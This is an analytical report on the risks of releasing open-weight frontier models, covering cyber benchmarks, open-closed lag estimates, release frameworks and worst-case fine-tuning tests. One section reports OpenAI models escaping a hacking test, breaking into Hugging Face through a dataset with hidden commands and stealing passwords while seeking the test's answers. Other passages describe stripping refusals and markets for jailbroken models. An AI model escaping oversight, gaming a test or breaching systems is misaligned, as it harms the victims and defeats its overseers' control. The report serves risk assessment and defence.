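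These assessments add less support than independent ones would. The Singapore document cites "Deep Ignorance" for the tenfold advantage, and Casper, who helped lead that study, contributed to both assessments. TamperBench tested many other defenses, but it concentrated on refusals and did not test filtering. Given what happened when outsiders tested TAR, it would be especially valuable for a separate team to run a hostile test of a large filtered model.

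Researchers are also still working on protections added after training. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026) describes a method meant to stop a released model from later learning a chosen skill, even from data not used to build the defense. If this worked on frontier models, it would address a weakness of filtering, which doesn't prevent a model from later learning what was filtered out.

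Most developers have published little about how they protect their weights. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded models or model families released in 2025, each from a different developer. The documentation for six mentioned choosing or removing data for safety, though some of it covered this in only a few sentences or was about later stages of training. None of the documentation mentioned training to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported testing versions of its model, gpt-oss, that it had deliberately retrained for harm. Developers may do more than they report, and the review predates releases such as Muse Spark Open, which Meta gave extra safety training.

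Developers have limited commercial reasons to build these protections, since the people the protections would stop are mostly not paying customers. Filters are among the easier protections to share, and the Singapore document recommends that developers pool filters for material such as bioweapon instructions, which no developer benefits from having in its training data. A smaller developer could then use a filter that others had built and tested, but would still have to apply it before training the model.

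## How much risk does an open-weight frontier release add?

In cybersecurity, where the evidence is best, the strongest open-weight models roughly match what the best closed models could do four to seven months earlier. No one can monitor or block the people who run private copies. Attackers already use open models, though British officials say these attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses that ordinary security practice would fix. Defenders use the same models, so any estimate of the risk has to count that benefit. In biology, tests show that AI models contain a great deal of knowledge, but it is much less clear whether an open release would help anyone build a weapon.

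### Six questions about added risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no risk if a hundred online videos explain the same thing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) adapts a method from computer security to estimate marginal risk in six steps. The table shows the steps and the paper's answers for one threat, the use of AI to search software for flaws.

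| Step | Question | Answer for automated flaw-finding in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws they can exploit. |
| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools. They need only one flaw, while defenders must fix them all. |
| Existing defenses | What already limits the harm? | Layered security, defenders' own searches, and rewards for people who report flaws. |
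| Added risk | What do open models change? | Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with them. |
| Ease of defense | Can defenders adapt? | Yes. The same models can help them find flaws and notice attacks. |
| Assumptions | What must hold for the answer to be right? | Defenders keep better tools and use them, and the balance between attack and defense doesn't change dramatically. |

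Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the added risk was low, but they reached a different conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, people without technical skill could then use the result, and victims had already come forward. The method can therefore produce evidence against open models as well as for them.

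The framework does not set a limit on acceptable risk. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes that it defines steps but no exact criteria. Two reviewers could agree that a model cuts the time needed for an attack by a third and still disagree about whether to release the model. The framework is more useful for finding gaps in an argument. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found that the analysis in six was incomplete. Those studies might still have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models increased it.

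The answers in the table also go out of date. In 2024, for example, there was no known case of an open model attacking a network by itself.

### What the Kimi K3 evaluation tested

On July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot published K3's weights, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported on the model's hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests.

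The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It tests whether a model can turn 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches. Early stages include crashing the software, and later ones include reading and changing memory that should be off limits. The last is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they choose and may gain control of the target.

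K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. All of K3's credit came from the earlier stages. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

The second test was a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must plan and carry out an entire attack. This range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so in six or seven out of ten.

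That one success shows that K3 can take over a small, weakly defended network if someone has already given it a way in. The range had no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted route to the end, so the same attack might fail on a real company's network.

The two institutes called their findings preliminary because K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Separate tests by the security firm Irregular are consistent with those findings. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was clearly more reliable than GLM-5.2 but had no verified solves on the firm's harder set of challenges.

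### What newer open models can do

K3's results were out of date within weeks. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 25, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in the company's own tests. GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4%, and the closed Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in source code and confirm them by triggering an error, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. GLM-5.3 had therefore caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them.

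Z.ai also used a third test with a similar name, ExploitGym, which has 869 tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 105 of them and K3 solved 36 under a time limit labeled two hours. noze points out that Z.ai adjusted this limit for each model's speed, so it does not represent two hours of actual elapsed time.

Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. Another organization with enough money and expertise could have tried something similar, so a model's scores at release don't set an upper limit on what people can later make it do.

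There is also evidence from outside the benchmarks. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from any visiting Firefox user's computer. An attacker would still have to lure people to the site and find something worth stealing, but the flaw was in a browser people actually use.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model had matched a closed one that was at the frontier in June. It compared the two on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. One of these, Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods turned off. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according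 to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but that is too few attempts for the difference to be meaningful. The cost is more informative, and *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts it at about $42 per successful run.

Neither model solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, which has no planted route, but closed models had by then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

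### Do small additions become a large one?

If developers compare each new model only with the best open model already available, each release may seem to add little risk, even as the increases add up. Suppose every developer accepts a release if it raises the best open score on ExploitBench by less than ten points. Six successive releases that each added nine points would all be acceptable, and together they would take open models from GLM-5.2's score to slightly above Mythos 5's.

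The best open score actually rose faster, by 30 points in roughly two months. K3 added about 8 of those points and GLM-5.3 added the other 22. Points are also a poor measure of danger. K3 could score 32% without once achieving the result attackers most want, so the next few points might matter more than all the earlier ones.

The simplest correction is to add a second comparison against a fixed date. A developer could ask what its model adds to last month's open models, and also what open models together have added since last year. The framework allows this, because Kapoor and colleagues say analysts may choose other baselines, including hypothetical ones.

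But the comparison with last month still matters to a developer deciding whether to release a single model. If an equally capable open model is already available, withholding another protects hardly anybody. If one would have appeared in two months anyway, publishing now adds about two months of exposure. The objection shows that a series of reasonable decisions can add up to a bad result, but not that any one of them was wrong.

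The total risk also depends on how quickly defenders adapt. Companies would have time to replace old systems if a series of small increases were spread over five years, but not if they came within two months.

### What can attackers get from closed models?

Comparisons between open and closed models usually measure capability, but an attacker cares about what a model will agree to do, and closed models increasingly refuse attackers' requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using their most capable models for hacking tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

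The institutes turned off the closed models' safeguards for the K3 evaluation, and AISI did the same with Mythos 5 in December. AISI tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it. The model refused nothing, so AISI did not have to modify it or trick it into helping. Testing without safeguards is the right way to compare abilities, but it makes the closed models look more available to criminals than they are.

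An invented example shows how much this can change the result. Suppose a closed model can complete 80 of 100 attack tasks, but its safeguards stop 90% of the attempts that would have succeeded, so an attacker completes 8. An open model that can complete only 50 of the tasks but never refuses lets the attacker complete all 50, which is 42 more than with the closed model.

The advantage shrinks if safeguards often fail. If they stop only half of the attempts, the closed model gives the attacker 40 successes and the open model adds just 10. Safeguards do sometimes fail, and Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell access to models whose safeguards have been defeated. Filtering is also difficult in this field, because a request to find flaws in a program may come from its owner. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) doubted that providers could reliably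 distinguish such a request from an attacker's.

The second objection is right that an open model adds more risk as closed models with the same abilities get better at refusing dangerous requests, even if nothing else about either model changes. The size of the effect depends on how often determined attackers get past the closed models' safeguards, which capability tests run with the safeguards off cannot measure.

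### What attackers have done so far

By the fall of 2026, attackers were using open models. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency explained that attackers were combining widely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These frameworks let an AI model run hacking tools by itself, and security professionals originally built them to test their own defenses. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

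The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. Attackers can now find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks are noisy, so they are easy to detect for now, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

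This account doesn't show how much of the rise came from open models, because it lists them alongside illegally resold access to models. GLM-5.3's weights came out a week before September, which is consistent with open models contributing to the rise, but the frameworks were spreading at the same time. Developers have no record of what attackers do with private copies, so public evidence will probably never show exactly how much open models contributed.

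The evidence fits Lambert's prediction in early October that an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos would bring "an acceleration" of existing trouble, not a new kind of risk. Some people had warned that such a release would be a disaster, but Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached that level a month earlier with little visible effect. After a run of serious software flaws came to light later in October, Lambert mostly stood by this view but regretted having called the outcome "fine."

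OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had used nearly the same word as a warning in August, when he wrote that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape." OpenAI competes with the developers of such models, but the NCSC, which has no such interest, gives a similar description. The two sides differ mainly about how bad an acceleration would be. Even attacks that use familiar methods can harm their victims, for example by causing a hospital to lose its records.

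It is also too early to treat the fall of 2026 as a full test. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as of November 3, British officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. K3.1 Pro's weights came out only in November. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses aren't yet reliable. His view contradicts one of the assumptions behind the low 2024 estimate.

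### How far behind are open models, and what is the delay worth?

AISI's first public estimate of the gap between open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), matched each open model with earlier closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. It used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that usually take ten years' experience in cybersecurity. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as two closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

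AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It trusts the longer figure less because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. A model can also stall on a range either because it lacks a particular skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

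Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index that covers hacking ability. Mozilla reports that Epoch's average lag for AI in general is about four months. Mozilla also made its own estimate from data on the length of the tasks each model can complete, measured in human working time.

| Estimate | What it covers | Open-weight model | Lag |
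|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | Three newer ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 months to the model's release, 5 to its weights |
| Epoch AI, reported by Mozilla | General ability | Average of many | About 4 months |
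| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | Average of many | 4.4 months |

Risk can grow even if open models stay equally far behind closed ones. AISI says that the gap has broadly held since July while the abilities of open models have risen, so attackers can do more each month. The same work also gets cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

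Averages also hide large differences between skills. In one test that Mozilla cites, a closed Gemini model found 89% of the facts hidden in very long texts, and V4-Pro found 41%. An attack that depends on reading all of a company's files might remain too hard for open models even after they make simpler attacks easy.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. To use it, someone has to find a software flaw using a closed model, the software's maker has to fix it, and customers have to install the fix, all before an open model can find the same flaw. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in April, the maker releases a fix in May, and an open model reaches the same level in September. By then, a company that updates its software every month has installed the fix, but a hospital scanner that no longer receives updates is still vulnerable,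 and attackers may even have learned where to look from the published fix.

More time would do little to fix the weaknesses the NCSC describes. Organizations already knew that they should remove forgotten passwords and protect their connections, and many had years to do it. The lag is most valuable against undiscovered flaws, because defenders with closed models can find them first.

### Counting the benefits

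The clearest example of an open model helping defenders comes from July 2026, when an AI system broke into Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder uploaded a dataset containing hidden commands, used it to run code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and spread to other systems over a weekend. The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events.

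The closed models Claude Opus and Fable refused to help, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, because the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. With GLM-5.2, the security team finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and none of the stolen passwords in the log left the company.

The intruder was a group of OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) is investigating the incident with outside advisers. Keeping the weights private did not prevent this attack, but OpenAI could find out what its models had done and stop them from doing it again.

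Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Providers could solve much of the problem by approving security teams in advance, although a small company might not think to apply until it was already under attack. Even with approval, the victim would have to send sensitive logs to another company to use a closed model.

Benefits need the same marginal analysis as risks. GLM-5.2 was already public when the attack happened, so the incident shows the value of having a capable open model, but not that defenders also needed GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro. They may well have needed a newer model, since a stronger attacker might leave evidence that GLM-5.2 couldn't interpret. A developer that makes this argument should still say what its new model lets defenders do that the last one didn't.

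The same question applies to other benefits. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. This is a strong argument for open weights but not for publishing a frontier model, which no phone could run. Safety research depends more on access to frontier models. AISI says some of its work requires access to weights, and researchers who can study only weaker models may miss problems that appear in stronger ones. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models reduce dependence on a few suppliers, so one model's flaw is less likely to affect thousands of products at once.

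These benefits and the risks can't be measured in the same unit, so a developer can't meaningfully subtract the harm of a hospital shutdown from the value of a cheaper coding assistant. The developer can still ask who receives each benefit, whether a closed or smaller model would provide it, and whether the people who benefit are also the ones exposed to the risk.

### What is known about biology

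The evidence on biological weapons is weaker, and cyber results can't substitute for it. AISI warns against using its July study to draw conclusions about other abilities.

Models know a lot of biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that frontier models outperformed experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The models first matched the experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and later outperformed them by up to 60%.

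But Kapoor and colleagues say that information might not be a major barrier to making a weapon, since an attacker also has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. They also cite two studies from 2024 in which a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the necessary information, compared with the internet. Those studies tested much weaker models than today's, though, and a model that can correct a failing experiment helps with the laboratory work in a way that a search engine doesn't.

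Open models are four months behind closed ones in general, but their lag in biology may be different. A developer can filter hazardous biology out of the training data, which might leave a strong open model far behind closed ones in this field alone. A model whose developer didn't filter might have no such gap.

Biological risk is also harder to judge than cybersecurity risk. Ordinary cyberattacks happen every day, so analysts can see whether they become more common. A biological attack could be extremely rare and catastrophic, so a year without one is weak evidence that the risk is low. Defenses against biological attacks also take longer. A software company can sometimes send out a fix within a day, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute.

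Estimating the risk added by a particular release would therefore take more than a test of the model's knowledge. Researchers could give one group of novices the open model, with its refusals removed, and another group only the internet and the open models already available. They could then count how many people in each group completed harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills.

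## What should a developer do before releasing the weights?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should find out what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. The developer should also let defenders and outside testers use the model while it can still decide not to publish. Most current proposals for responsible release include some version of these steps, but they are much vaguer about how much risk is too much, and they give the license almost no role.

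In these proposals, "responsible" describes how a developer decides whether to release the weights, whatever the outcome. Someone may later misuse a model even if the company tested it carefully, and a model released without any testing may happen to cause no harm.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI's GPT-2 is the best-known early case of staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and tests the model between them. In February 2019, OpenAI published a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it worked with outside researchers who studied how convincing readers found the model's text and whether extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

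Delaying the release of GPT-2 protected the public for less time than OpenAI had planned. In August, two outside researchers published a full-size replica they had trained themselves. Holding a model back helps only until someone else publishes an equivalent, which took about six months for GPT-2.

Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, set out a wider range of choices in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). At one end, a developer keeps the model to itself, and at the other it publishes everything, including the data. The options in between are staged release, a website where people can use the model, an API, and downloadable weights. More open releases let more outsiders examine the model but leave the developer with less control over it.

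Later that year, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models would be too risky to open, at least at first. They wanted developers to assess the risks before deciding, and to look for other ways to get the benefits of openness. One is structured access, which lets approved people use or study a model under conditions while the weights stay private. For example, a university team could examine a model's internal calculations on the developer's computers.

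In 2023 this advice had little effect on open-weight developers, because no open model came close to the frontier, as *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) points out. By 2026 it applied to Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and several other models.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The most detailed current proposal is the framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026. It adapts an earlier framework for all frontier models to open-weight releases. It covers only models near the frontier in some dangerous field, so it would not apply to a small translation model.

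Under the framework, developers should weigh four factors together. One is the deployment environment, the setting in which people run the model, including the laws that apply and who oversees its use. A company that hosts its own model knows a good deal about this setting, but published weights may be used in settings as different as a bank, a clinic and a server rented by a criminal.

The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause the harm. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might cause it into four levels: ordinary users who rely on tricks others have published, skilled developers with one powerful computer, professional teams that can retrain the whole model, and organizations with resources like the original developer's.

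Enabling capability is what the model can contribute to a particular harm, especially any ability the harm requires. For an open model, the developer has to measure what a well-resourced attacker could make the model do by fine-tuning it. Societal resilience is how well people could withstand the harm and recover from it. For example, DNA suppliers strengthen it by checking orders for dangerous sequences.

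A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threat sources and the capability together create more risk than society can absorb. The framework gives no formula for deciding this and recommends "a holistic judgment."

Resilience is the hardest factor to apply. Tse and colleagues say that the same model can fall above or below the threshold depending on the "receiving society," but weights on a public website are available to every society at once. A developer might reasonably think its own country's banks are ready for a model that would be ruinous for a poorer country's hospitals. Tse and colleagues don't say whose resilience should count.

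### Why open weights need a lower threshold

Tse and colleagues argue that a developer that plans to publish a model's weights should set a lower threshold for treating a capability as dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a certain kind of attack, and society could cope with ten successes. If a hosted service turns away 90% of them, 100 get through, and the developer could tolerate one in ten of them succeeding. If the weights are public, all 1,000 can use the model, and the tolerable success rate falls to one in a hundred.

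The difference depends on how well the hosted service blocks attackers. If it turned away only half of them, 500 would get through and the tolerable rate would be one in fifty, just twice the rate for open weights. So a developer with poor controls on its own service can't claim much extra safety from keeping a model closed. Tse and colleagues also think the threshold for open models could rise over time if the many people who examine them find and fix problems together.

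The framework then sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | What the developer has concluded | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have uncensored or retrained for harm. | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reported problems. |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the websites that distribute the model take further measures. | Widens access in stages, limits it to approved users, or offers the model as a service while it considers releasing the weights. |
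| Red | The model has crossed a red line for a specific danger, such as biological weapons. | Suspends or postpones the release. |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A company can manage a yellow model's risk with controls on its own service, but those controls don't apply to copies others run once it publishes the weights. For a developer that wants to publish, yellow therefore mostly means "not yet." More refusal training won't by itself move the model to green, because the model must still qualify as green after attackers remove its refusals. If a developer discovers after publication that its model belongs in the red zone, it can only ask websites, hosting providers and defenders to limit the damage.

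A zone rating also goes out of date, so under the framework developers should re-test a model whenever they materially change its training data, post-training, architecture, ability to use tools, or release method. Releasing the weights of a hosted model counts as such a change, even if the model itself stays the same.

The framework requires the most testing for models that exceed the best closed ones and accepts "lighter-touch measures" for those well below them, which looks too lenient. Closed models refuse many attackers' requests, so an open model could trail them by six months and still be the most dangerous one available without restrictions. A better rule would require the full set of tests for any model that would become the strongest open one in a dangerous field.

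Licenses hardly appear in the framework. Tse and colleagues cite a Chinese standards committee that wants developers to state which uses they prohibit, and they warn that use restrictions often don't carry over to derivative models. A model's zone doesn't depend on its license terms, so a developer can't move a model from the yellow zone to the green by adding a ban on hacking.

Z.ai staff helped write the framework, which presents the company's own release of GLM-5.3 as good practice. It states that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Its only source for this is a Z.ai post dated August 14, before the weights were public, so the post could announce the plan but couldn't confirm that Z.ai followed it.

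### What other proposals add

*Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, also argues that a model's openness should depend on demonstrated safety. It objects that one company can judge a model too dangerous to open while another openly releases a similar one after minimal testing. To prevent this, it proposes that government AI safety institutes develop common risk thresholds. Developers could then make a safety case, a structured argument that links a precise claim about safety to the evidence for it.

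For models that exceed the thresholds but would be valuable to science, *Beyond the Binary* proposes downloads for verified researchers only. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already give data only to approved users, who must protect it. Researchers who don't need the weights could work in a sandbox, a closed environment that lets them experiment with the model but not copy it. *Beyond the Binary* also acknowledges that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

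The sandbox is the safer of these options because an approved user who receives the weights can leak them, and the release is then as permanent as if the developer had published them. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks the weights were circulating publicly. A leak of medical records is serious too, but the records can't be used to build new tools for an attack, as model weights can.

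*Beyond the Binary* is the most direct of the proposals about licenses, stating that they give "little practical security" once the weights are public. It cites reports that people adapted Meta's models for Chinese military use although the license prohibited it. It recommends that developers do more than write license terms, but doesn't tell them to drop the terms.

Few developers come close to these standards. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly evaluate open models with methods designed for closed ones. They set four criteria for evaluating open models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none. Such evaluation is part of releasing a model responsibly, and a license cannot provide it.

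Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from July 2026, explains most fully what each stage of a staged release is for. Early access lets defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the model. If defenders can also fine-tune it, they can build defensive tools, such as programs that detect dangerous requests. Vetted safety researchers can study the model's internals, and a period of monitored public use shows what kinds of misuse to expect after the controls end. The stages need not end in publication. The company says a developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage, and move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still useful.

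Thinking Machines recommends offering a fine-tuning service as a stage between an ordinary API and open weights. Customers can adapt the model to their own data, while the provider can still monitor them and cut off their access. This safety argument doesn't depend on who makes it, though Thinking Machines has a commercial reason to recommend such services because it sells one, called Tinker.

Thinking Machines also describes how it tested Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights. It ran its own tests and gave four outside organizations early access. Two of them were FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. Tse and colleagues leave such loss-of-control risks off their list because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse. Thinking Machines then trained versions of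 Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found that they remained comparable to existing open models. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

Outsiders had little of this when the weights came out. Willison (2026) noted in *Inkling* on July 16 that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from US labs. The fuller account followed about two weeks later. Thinking Machines did hold back the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing them.

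Thinking Machines released Inkling under Apache 2.0, which restricts no uses, and its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* never mentions the license. The company's case for the release therefore rests entirely on its testing and on what other open models could already do. It describes the post as "not a complete release standard." It has yet to say what evidence should move a model to the next stage or stop it, and a developer under commercial pressure has the most to gain from leaving those criteria undefined.

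### Testing the worst case

In a worst-case test, the developer modifies its own model as a capable attacker would and measures the result. OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that developers had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, which describes only the released version.

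The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget, who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could retrain it extensively. Acting as that attacker, the team produced one version of the larger gpt-oss model that refused almost nothing, and others that were as capable in biology or hacking as it could make them. It never released any of these versions.

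The researchers compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, to judge how dangerous gpt-oss could become in absolute terms. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. To judge what the release would add, the researchers also compared the versions with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

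In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest open model, though often by very little. It roughly tied with K2 on practical laboratory knowledge and came out slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Its clearest lead was on a new test of how well models troubleshoot experiments, where the original gpt-oss also beat the other open models. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek with web browsing.

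Retraining hardly improved the model's hacking. No version beat o3, and none completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and extra training on hacking didn't fix them. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many tries when searching public code on a private computer, but would probably attract attention on a live network.

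Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance the frontier. They say this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with open models may overstate the risk that gpt-oss adds, because the team retrained gpt-oss but not the others. Retrained versions of K2 or DeepSeek might have scored higher. The estimate of absolute danger could be too low, because Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and a real attacker might do better.

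The result also depends on OpenAI having correctly judged o3 to be below the "High" threshold, since the study uses o3 as its example of a model below it. OpenAI also uses that threshold for hosted models. The reasoning of Tse and colleagues implies that an open model should face a lower one, so a score just below o3's would not settle whether to publish.

OpenAI let outside reviewers criticize the study before it was finished, including METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR paid particular attention to the test of finding errors in protocols, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which the expert baseline had not been beaten. OpenAI reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR judged that the company had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. Outside review of this kind is a stronger check than a developer's own word, although OpenAI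 still chose which advice to take.

The method is still useful, but the result may not apply to newer models. In 2025, gpt-oss gained little from extra training in hacking because its general abilities were too weak. Open models have since become much better at long tasks, so a 2026 model might gain far more from similar training.

The original developer is also in the best position to run a tampering test. Casper and colleagues point out that the computing needed for fine-tuning makes these tests hard to run across the thousands of models on a site like Hugging Face. A company that has just trained a frontier model already has the computers and staff to run them on its own model.

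### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a service on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights. According to KIberblick, the company said that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. Four days later, *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that the model was still in limited release with trusted partners. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws.

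The partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms such as Qi An Xin and Venustech. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which uses the company's Chinese name, reports that the trials found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 major software projects. More than 1,000 were medium or high risk, and some were in Android, Windows and macOS.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28, later than Z.ai had announced. The company said it had added two weeks of safety assessment because of the model's hacking ability, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026).

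This was a real staged release. To carry it out, Z.ai missed its own deadline and published unflattering information about its model. KIberblick considers the model card unusually open for reporting that the gains were largest "further up the exploitation chain," where a flaw becomes a working attack. The delay also helped defenders somewhat, if the software makers received and fixed the flaws that the partners found.

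But two weeks is a short head start. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and customers then need time to install the fix. Many of the 2,436 flaws were probably still unfixed when the model that found them became available for anyone to download. A longer delay would also have had drawbacks, because other developers were close behind and defenders outside the partner group had to wait for the weights. Z.ai could have explained how it weighed these drawbacks against the risk from unfixed flaws, and why it thought two weeks was enough.

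The trials also answer only some of the questions in Z.ai's framework. The thousands of flaws found show that the model is strong, but not how much stronger a version retrained for attacks would be. Under the framework, Z.ai should publish only if it considers the risk from such a version broadly acceptable. ITHome's report gives the length of the final assessment but none of its results. The security review in the GLM-5.3 license can't make up for the missing results, because it applies to a few large hosting companies and not to people who alter their own copies.

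Outsiders could check some of Z.ai's claims once they had the weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. This supports Z.ai's warning about the model's abilities, but it came two months too late to inform the decision. The effect of the added safeguards is harder to check because the public never had the weights from August 14, so only Z.ai can fully compare the model before and after the safeguards were added.

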